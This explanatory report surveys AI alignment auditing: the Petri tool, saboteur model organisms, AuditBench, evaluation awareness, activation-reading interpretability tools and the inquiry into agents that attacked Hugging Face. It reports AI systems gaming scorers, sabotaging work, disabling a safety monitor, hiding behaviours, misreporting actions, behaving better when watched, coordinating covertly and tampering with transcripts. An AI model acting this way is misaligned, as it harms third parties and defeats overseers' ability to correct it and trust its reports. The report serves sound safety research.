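| Red-teaming agent | Look for any worrying behaviour | Hundreds of probing conversations in parallel | Found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours | Produces many suspicious transcripts that a person must read |

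A single investigator run that finds nothing offers little reassurance, since single runs miss the objective 87% of the time. For the pooled result, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and used another system to combine their findings. By comparison, four independent runs would include at least one success 43% of the time. If the pool was larger than four, either the agents tended to fail together or the combining system sometimes failed to identify a correct answer.

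Even 42% may be an overestimate. Anthropic developed the investigator on the same hidden-objective game that it used for the test, and acknowledges that this could make the results unrepresentative. Searching the training data and reading the model's internal activity were key to winning, and outside auditors of a closed model usually can't do either.

The evaluation builder had an easier task because a researcher told it which behaviour to look for. Bloom, a public tool for the same kind of work, takes a description of a behaviour and measures how often and how severely it occurs across automatically generated scenarios. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that the tool's results correlate strongly with their hand labels.

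The red-teaming agent's detection rate of 7 out of 10 comes from a very small sample, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. The rate also doesn't account for the work that false alarms create for whoever has to read the transcripts.

### Petri: seeds, an auditor and a judge

In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a public tool for this kind of broad search. A researcher writes seed instructions in plain English, each describing a situation to try. For each seed, an auditor model makes a plan and invents the setting. It writes the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), then plays the user and simulates the tools' responses. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. It can also "prefill" a reply by writing the first few words and letting the model being tested continue.

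A judge model then scores the transcript. According to *Inspect Petri*, Meridian Labs' documentation for the current version, the judge can rate 38 qualities from 1 to 10 and justifies each score in writing, citing specific messages as evidence.

Anthropic first tried Petri on 14 models with 111 seeds. In some scenarios, the model worked as an agent in a fictional organisation and came across evidence of wrongdoing while doing a routine task such as summarising documents for a meeting. Several models tried to report the organisation to outsiders. The researchers then varied one factor at a time and found that models reported less when their instructions gave them less freedom to act or when the organisation's leaders weren't involved in the wrongdoing. Some models still tried to report organisations for acts that the scenario made clear were harmless, such as adding sugar to sweets or releasing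 clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggests that these models may have been influenced more by familiar story patterns than by an aim to prevent harm.

A model's average score depends on which seeds the researchers chose, so it can't show how often the model would misbehave in real use, but it can show which of two models did worse on the same seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the library to 181 seeds and ran each one with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Judges from three companies scored every transcript, which gave 1,086 sets of scores per model and made the comparison less dependent on any one judge. xAI's Grok 4 stood out because it often acted without being asked and then misrepresented what it had done.

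Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to study whether models would sabotage AI research. With version 3, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see its results as neutral. This helps, but a company that audits its own model still chooses the seeds and decides what to publish. Anthropic has published some unfavourable results, reporting in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 was a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour.

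### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Anthropic uses Claude models to help build later ones, so a model that aimed to harm the company could do so through that work. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the company's audit would detect such a model. The researchers started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with knowledge of Anthropic's internal work, and fine-tuned it into three saboteurs that sometimes deleted data, broke code or gave bad advice when a task seemed to belong to Anthropic. They also included two benign models, the starting model itself and a version trained on documents based on Claude's constitution, which sets out the principles Claude should follow.

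Anthropic's internal version of Petri audited all five models with the same settings as a real audit, using about 700 seeds to generate about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, who reviews the company's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. Bowman got all five right, putting the probability of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. The saboteur stopped the crashes by making the functions that supplied the monitor's warning patterns return empty lists, so the monitor could no longer detect deception.

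The auditing agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It almost always flagged the sabotage when it scored individual transcripts, but the evidence was lost when it averaged the scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. The benign models also misbehaved fairly often, so their averages were hard to distinguish from the saboteurs'. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. This suggests that the agent should sort the transcripts and a person should read the worst ones instead of relying on the agent's summary.

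Coin flips would classify all five models correctly once in 32 tries, so Bowman's result was probably not luck. But five models are too few to estimate error rates. A method that detects only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that wrongly flags 78% of benign models would still clear both benign models about 5% of the time.

The saboteurs were also easier targets because nobody had trained them to hide from auditors. Two of them learned from examples of a model trying to sabotage subtly, but all three sometimes took destructive actions that no honest mistake could explain. A more careful saboteur might work only slightly below its ability. Each transcript would then look innocent, and an auditor would have to compare average performance across many tasks. Treutlein and colleagues say they have not seen their current auditing agents make such comparisons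 effectively.

### Do more tools make a better auditor?

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *AuditBench*. They implanted 14 behaviours in a Llama model, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests, and invented citations. They trained it either on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used examples of evasive answers, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours, two training methods and two levels of concealment gave 56 models. They report that the stronger method cut confessions from about 51% to 2% in models trained on documents, and from 9% to 1% in those trained on conversations.

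The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It could always chat with the model under test, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it had an extra tool. It ran 16 times on each model in each set-up and ended every run with up to ten guesses. A run counted as a success if a judge model found the implanted behaviour among the guesses, even if up to nine others were wrong.

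| What the agent had besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
| User simulation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts and summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

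With text completion, the model continues plain text outside the usual chat format. With user simulation, it writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. User simulation worked best for exposing a model that gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the agent the clue it needed. On the versions that concealed this behaviour less, the agent found it in 29 of 32 runs, but rarely did with chat alone.

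The three tools helped only when a second model generated a varied set of inputs. Without the second model, the agent didn't use text completion at all in two thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model being tested would probably have written anyway.

Some tools made the agent worse by distracting it. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries asked some questions about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. They found a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone. They did better on a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong, finding this behaviour in 41 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. Petri's standard seeds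 mostly concern sabotage in high-stakes situations, so they were a poor match for many of the behaviours in this test.

The average success rate was 22.2% on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with the stronger concealment. Nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use tools better, which is plausible given how small their investigator was. For now, a tool that provides good evidence when a researcher tests it separately may not help an agent.

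### When the model notices the test

A model that recognises an audit may behave better than it does in real use. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Haiku 4.5 because the model often said it was being tested, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2025).

Some clues that a model is being tested come from the task itself, since few office assistants ever find proof of a crime and have the means to report it. Others come from flaws in the simulation, such as a user who talks unnaturally or a tool whose outputs contradict each other. Anthropic tried to remove these flaws from Petri. A classifier now checks each of the auditor's actions and sends back any that look implausible to be rewritten, and people added more realistic details to the seeds. The rate at which Claude models said they were being tested fell by a median of 47.3% with both changes, 37.2% with the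 classifier alone and 21.7% with the new seeds alone.

The more realistic scenarios also hid the opportunities for misbehaviour better, and some models overlooked them. A lower rate of misbehaviour can therefore mean that a model did not notice the opportunity. The measurement also counts only models that mention the test, so it would miss any model that recognises the test without mentioning it.

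Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, measured how realistic audits are without relying on the audited model's own statements. A judge model compares a transcript of an audit with one of real use and picks which is the audit. The "realism win rate" is how often the judge picks wrong, and it would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8% in scenarios designed to elicit cheating on programming tasks. This didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated.

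Making the test more realistic helped much less when a model learned it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate stayed near zero with real materials, reached 15.0% after the researchers rewrote the scenario, and was 19.3% with both changes. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations about harmful subjects for tests. Some situations may always look suspicious because they are rare.

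A newer method lets the model under test criticise a draft of the auditor's next action and choose the most realistic version. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), this raised the audit's win rate against real transcripts from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8, from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5 and from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. All four models can still usually spot the audit beside a real transcript. The method also assumes the model gives honest criticism, which an auditor can't take for granted when the model's honesty is in question.

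How much this recognition changes behaviour is less clear. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5 largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far affected the model's behaviour only modestly. Later models may differ. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

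Anthropic reports that in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, a judge found signs that the model internally recognised a test and that this shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects, in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, that the company gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Auditors could estimate this by running the same scenarios with and without explicitly telling the model that they are tests, as peralice did. A large difference would mean that good behaviour in an audit is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

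### Implanted and natural flaws

Implanted behaviours may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident, or simply different from them. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, which natural flaws may not do. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that their saboteur models made some incriminating statements only because of how the models were trained. In AuditBench, the average success rate ranged from 51.3% for the easiest type of model to 22.2% for the hardest, even though the 14 behaviours were the same. A detection rate therefore depends heavily on how researchers implanted the flaw, as well as on the auditor's skill.

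Implanted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained to conceal their flaws, whereas many accidental flaws are easy to see once someone creates the right situation. Nobody knows which effect is larger for the models that matter most.

In the method's defence, the same agents have found behaviours nobody planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent found the "spiritual bliss" state in Claude 4, in which its conversations drift towards spiritual themes. Petri found the whistleblowing and Grok 4's misleading accounts of its own actions, and Anthropic also reports that released models attempted to subvert oversight in tests.

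This reply rebuts the claim that auditing agents can find only artificial flaws. But it doesn't establish a detection rate, because nobody has a complete list of a released model's flaws, so ten discoveries could be most of them or a tiny fraction. Some of the discoveries also depend on unusual conditions. The models in the whistleblowing scenarios had powerful tools, broad access to information and explicit permission to act independently, so whistleblowing could be rare in practice.

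Implanted behaviours remain the better evidence for comparing auditors and tools, especially when a result holds across several ways of implanting them. Developers could also check whether earlier audits had flagged the serious flaws that users discover after release, and publish the tally. This test needs no implanting, but it would count only the flaws that somebody eventually noticed.

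## Explaining a model's internal activity with another model

A model can recognise a test and change its behaviour without mentioning it, so an auditor who reads only its answers may never find out. An auditor with access to the weights can also examine the network's internal activity while the model answers. This activity consists of numbers, and researchers increasingly use a second AI model to translate them into words.

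### Neurons, activations and features

A neuron is one of a neural network's processing units, and its activation is the number it outputs for a particular input. Unlike the weights, activations change with every token the model processes. For each token, a language model also keeps a list of thousands of numbers that every layer reads and updates. Researchers also call this list an activation, and most recent methods explain these lists rather than single neurons.

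Single neurons can be hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses each one for several unrelated purposes. Researchers therefore began looking for features, patterns across many neurons that each correspond to one concept. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns a large dictionary of these patterns and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly.

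### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the description of neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Their procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads texts marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. A model that sees only the description and a new text predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
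3. Software calculates the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is the description's score.

Suppose the description is "names of painkillers" and the new text is "take some aspirin or ibuprofen".

| | take | some | aspirin | or | ibuprofen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |

The averages are 1.8 and 2. We subtract each row's average from its numbers, multiply the results token by token and add them up, which gives 22. The squared differences from the average add up to 24.8 in the first row and 22 in the second, so the correlation is:

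```
r = 22 / √(24.8 × 22) = 0.94
```

Perfect predictions score 1, and useless ones score about 0. Testing on new text prevents a description from scoring well just by listing the original examples. But a description can still be wrong in ways that the test texts don't reveal. If painkillers were the only medicines in those texts, "names of medicines" would score as well as "names of painkillers".

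OpenAI ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Only about one description in 300 (over 1,000 in total) scored at least 0.8, and most scored poorly. Descriptions written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4's skill at writing them probably wasn't the main problem. Many neurons may have no short description. Researchers later applied similar procedures to the features of sparse autoencoders, and some now train a model to describe a whole activation in words, without first splitting it into features.

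### Agents that run their own experiments

A fixed set of examples may not reveal why a neuron responds. If a neuron in an image model is active for photos of dogs on grass, it might respond to the dog, the grass or the combination. An agent could find out by testing the neuron on generated pictures of dogs on sand and of grass without dogs.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which wrote code to run an image model, generated or edited pictures, and revised its hypothesis after each result. The researchers tested it on artificial neurons whose behaviour they had chosen, and on real neurons that human experts also described. MAIA's descriptions were about as good as the experts', but it sometimes looked for confirmation of its first idea and still needed supervision.

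Newer agents often start with evidence that another tool extracted from a language model. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a 2026 method called Diff Mining, which compares a fine-tuned model with its original and gives an agent revealing tokens. In models with implanted biases, it identified more than a third of the biases without any questions aimed at them. It missed many, but an auditor could use the tokens before knowing what to look for.

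### Asking questions about an activation

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer plain-English questions about activations. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it explains. Its prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?", and software inserts activations from the original model at the placeholders.

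The oracle is trained on questions with known answers. Some are about the system prompt that the original model received, and others are yes-or-no questions from existing datasets. In a third kind, the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. These questions can be made from any text, so their supply is unlimited. The training set had about a million examples, and training took 10 GPU hours for a model with 8 billion weights.

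Researchers tested the oracle on models that had been set up to conceal information. In one task, they had fine-tuned a model to give hints about a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. In another, the model followed hidden instructions in its prompt, and the oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best text-only method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks. On the third, clever prompting would have worked better.

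Karvonen and colleagues' oracle names the right word 21% of the time and rarely includes a warning that its answer may be wrong. They didn't train it to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when its confidence is low.

An oracle can also answer correctly using only the text that produced an activation. The activation contains traces of that text, so the oracle could reconstruct the text and answer from it, which researchers call text inversion. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then took activations from the sentence "My name is Maria Silva" and asked for Maria's favourite food, which the sentence doesn't mention. Oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time and untrained copies about 5%, while an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. So the oracles read information that wasn't in the text, but not very reliably.

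In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the problem to the training questions, many of which asked for details that the activations probably didn't contain. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's written reasoning in two and write a question about the second half. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first half but plausibly answerable from its activations. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They describe the gain in capability as marginal, but the new oracle follows instructions better and its answers are less vague.

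Asking an oracle the same question repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word game, one of their oracles was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers drew ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. This works when wrong guesses vary, so it wouldn't catch an oracle that made the same mistake every time.

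Oracles built on Qwen models tended to answer "No" to everything, which gave them 50% accuracy on a test for flattery. Yet their internal preference for "Yes" over "No" was usually higher when the flattery was real, so they had information that their answers didn't show. To find out whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment", *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) puts the options to an oracle in both orders and averages the results, because an oracle may favour whichever option comes last.

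*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what an oracle can describe. An oracle can have a blind spot for one particular concept, so its failure to mention a secret is poor evidence that the model it is examining has none.

### Rebuilding the activation from its description

An oracle helps only if the auditor thinks of the right question, and the question itself may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, remove the question. Their training signal also avoids the need for known answers. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so nobody can directly check a description of it. The researchers instead check whether the description contains enough information to rebuild the activation:

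1. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text.
2. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The reconstructor learns at the same time.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

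```
variance explained = 1 − E / M
```

The autoencoder explains a fraction 1 − E/M of the variance, where E is the average squared error of the rebuilt activations and M is the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. If E is 0.3 and M is 1, the fraction is 0.7. Both copies are first trained on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the fraction to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 0.6–0.8.

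The reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true, and the two copies could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. None of these changes reduced the explained variance much, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information.

The method helped researchers investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in other languages. In one case where the model replied in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the Russian reply. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they later found such examples in the data.

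Anthropic also gave the autoencoder to an agent auditing a model whose hidden objective, taken from the company's 2025 work, was to exploit reward models' supposed biases. The autoencoder let agents find the root cause without searching the training data, which matters for outside auditors who can get a model's weights but not its training set. However, the autoencoder began as a copy of the flawed model, so it may already have contained information about the biases, and a version trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. When agents could search the part of the data that contained the fake study, searching alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

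### Useful descriptions with false details

Plausible explanations of a model's activity are often unfaithful, meaning that they don't describe what the model actually computes. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. One judge model was given only an autoencoder's description and answered questions about the original text, or picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge model compared each claim in the description with the text.

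| Model explained | Questions answered correctly | Continuation identified | Claims the text doesn't support | Share of the description those claims take up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% | 56.9% |

A description can be informative even if most of its claims are unsupported. In one example, a passage gives a singer's stage name and real name. The description shows that the passage is about someone's real name, but it gives three different invented names.

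The table somewhat overstates the problem for auditors. A description might correctly report that the model suspected it was being tested even if nothing in the text supports that claim, and auditors look inside a model to find such things. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that they measure whether the text supports a claim, not whether the claim is accurate about the model's computation. But only claims about the text are easy to check, and a high failure rate among them is a reason to distrust the others.

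Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific names or quotations, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They look for themes that recur across descriptions and check anything important by another method. An auditor should do the same, and should not present an isolated detail from a description as a finding.

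More training may not fix the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved.

They also identify a case where the reward gives no credit for correct information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly narrows this to "east or west". The reconstructor has to guess one direction. If it guesses east, its squared error is 0 or 4, which averages 2. Without the description, the same guess would have squared errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The reward is therefore no higher, even though the description rules out half the possibilities.

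The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a blurred copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help to sharpen it. If the blurred copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" is now enough for the reconstructor to choose east. In tests on three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. It still doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true.

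### Changing the activation to test the explanation

A description of an activation can help predict a model's behaviour even if the model doesn't use the information in the description. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activation and see whether the behaviour changes as the description implies.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". The autoencoder's description of the next token suggested that the model already planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added the difference to the model's real activation:

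```
new activation = h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|
```

Here h is the original activation, Δ is the difference between the two reconstructions, and α sets the strength of the change. The vertical bars mean the length of a list of numbers, so Δ contributes only its direction. When α was high enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

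The edit may have just made the word "mouse" more likely, regardless of what the model had planned. A second experiment is more convincing. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and applied the resulting difference to the model's internal activity at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the description seems to have captured something about the reward that influenced the choice. This result supports only the edited part of the description. The description of the couplet also contained a verse that appeared nowhere in the prompt.

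### Comparing with a reader who sees only the text

Examining a model's internal activity is worthwhile only if it reveals more than a careful reader could learn from the transcript. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on all five tests they used to track their autoencoders' progress. Karvonen and colleagues found that their oracle could detect when a model was making things up, but that simple prompting also worked well.

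Bauer and colleagues made the comparison on a harder question, why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Given only the last activation, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5. With activations from the last 50 tokens it scored 2.10, which is still poor but beat the same model answering from the full text. They also note that in many settings, a person reaches the same insight by reading the chain of thought. A newer test called CHIVE, which Lek and colleagues cite, measures whether such tools help predict how a model's behaviour would change, beyond what the original text already reveals.

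*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) makes the reliance on text explicit. The system reconstructs the source text from an activation, and a separate model answers questions from the reconstruction. It recovered the gist up to 17.1 percentage points better than the strongest alternative, and details up to 9.3 points better. A user can inspect the reconstructed text to see where an answer came from. But an auditor who already has the transcript doesn't need a reconstruction, so this version helps mainly when the activation contains something the transcript lacks.

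A model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested could be such a case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged a response if the description of any token referred to a test. The method flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing. It also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

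The verbaliser, a copy of Opus 4.6, might have supplied the suspicion itself. It could recognise a well-known exam question from traces in the activation even if the original model had not thought about being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that the verbaliser has less material for its own inferences because it sees only one activation at a time. When they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, the share of flagged responses fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations. The same could happen if the verbaliser were guessing from the text, so this result doesn't show whether the suspicion came from the verbaliser or the original model.

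In another check, the researchers added a signal for "this is a test" to the model's activations, and the method flagged more responses. Subtracting the signal had the opposite effect. This shows that the autoencoder can read a strong signal that the researchers added, but it can miss suspicion that is plainly present. On a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about its suspicions more often than the autoencoder detected them, and even descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The method is therefore better for comparing two tests than for measuring how often a model suspects it is being tested.

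### From complete accounts to production monitors

Many researchers once hoped to explain a network completely by identifying its parts and how they work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from this goal to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

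Cammarata, who worked on the 2023 OpenAI study, thinks the outlook for the original goal is much better than this suggests. People could understand almost none of the neurons in the last layer of an early image model. After ordinary design improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. Cammarata reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in far larger models too, and presents the wider argument as a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, understanding most neurons individually doesn't yet explain how they produce a particular answer.

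Simpler tools may help check the text that explainers write. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", a fixed calculation that lists words for the concepts a model represents at a given layer. Its output is only a list of words, so it can't contain an invented story, but some of the words are spurious and the researchers have to filter them out.

Lindsey considers this work urgent mainly because reading what models write may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

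The published error rates support that caution. In the small sample of coding sessions, the autoencoder flagged 4% of harmless conversations. A monitor with that error rate would raise 40,000 false alarms per million harmless conversations, and its written explanations of them could contain invented details. Anthropic's production monitors may be much more accurate.

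## Investigating agent transcripts after an incident

When monitors miss a problem, investigators have to work out what happened, mostly from the agents' transcripts. The inquiry into the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much of this work people can now delegate to AI, and what goes wrong when they do. The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

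### The incident and the questions

OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and some of these agents looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. They found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 1,200 agents ended up using this message board. Around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

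OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the benchmark contributed. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone else.

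The last exclusion turned out to matter. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that details of many other cases had surfaced by mid-September, including an attack by OpenAI agents on a software repository. Readers of an inquiry can therefore learn the truth about one incident and still underestimate the wider problem.

### Three visits to OpenAI

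The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice.

| Visit | Transcripts available | Limit on tokens per minute | Sampled messages they could trace to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | 40 million | No check yet |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 180 million | 3 of 15 messages about the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 400 million | 99 of 100 messages of all kinds |

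OpenAI had picked the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. Such a search can miss anything the company doesn't already know to look for. For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule and supplied every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that matched a search for the message board's address. An outsider can check this rule more easily because it doesn't depend on a theory of the attack.

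The investigators also received a copy of the message board. Its 1.2 million entries made up just over 70,000 messages and files, because agents had split their files into hundreds or thousands of fragments. On the third visit, the investigators discovered that agents had tampered with some of the transcripts, although every case they found was a small and obvious test.

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so limits on how many tokens a model could process per minute affected what the investigators could do. If the average was 5 million, the whole set would contain 6.5 billion tokens. Reading it once would take about 2 hours and 40 minutes at 40 million tokens a minute, or 16 minutes at 400 million. The investigators eventually read the whole set twelve times, which would take more than 32 hours at the lower limit and just over three at the higher one. They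 estimate that they used about $400,000 worth of credits, which OpenAI provided for free. They took no other payment from the company.

### From transcripts to findings

GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, often as a main agent that managed a large tree of sub-agents. In outline, the work went like this:

1. The investigators chose a behaviour to look for, such as deceiving humans, deleting messages or helping other agents at a cost to oneself.
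2. GPT-5.6 Sol read every transcript in sections. It listed the entries that showed the behaviour, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5.
3. An analysis agent read the entries with the highest ratings and a random sample of the rest. It went back to some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions.
4. Other agents matched messages on the board to the agents that had written and read them, so that the investigators could follow an idea from one agent to the next.
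5. The investigators read the write-ups and looked at selected passages themselves.

They ran steps 2 and 3 for twelve behaviours. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these sweeps, so it is a judge model's count. Another sweep looked for agents that tried to warn a human about what was happening. It found three to six that briefly considered it and none that did. This result is striking, but it holds only if the sweep missed no such agents, and Wijk and colleagues give no measured detection rate for it.

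Step 5 was the bottleneck. The analysis agents reduced the number of transcripts the investigators had to read, but they wrote well over a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. For three of the twelve behaviours, the investigators had no time to read and use much of the analysis from their final sweep.

### Checking the data

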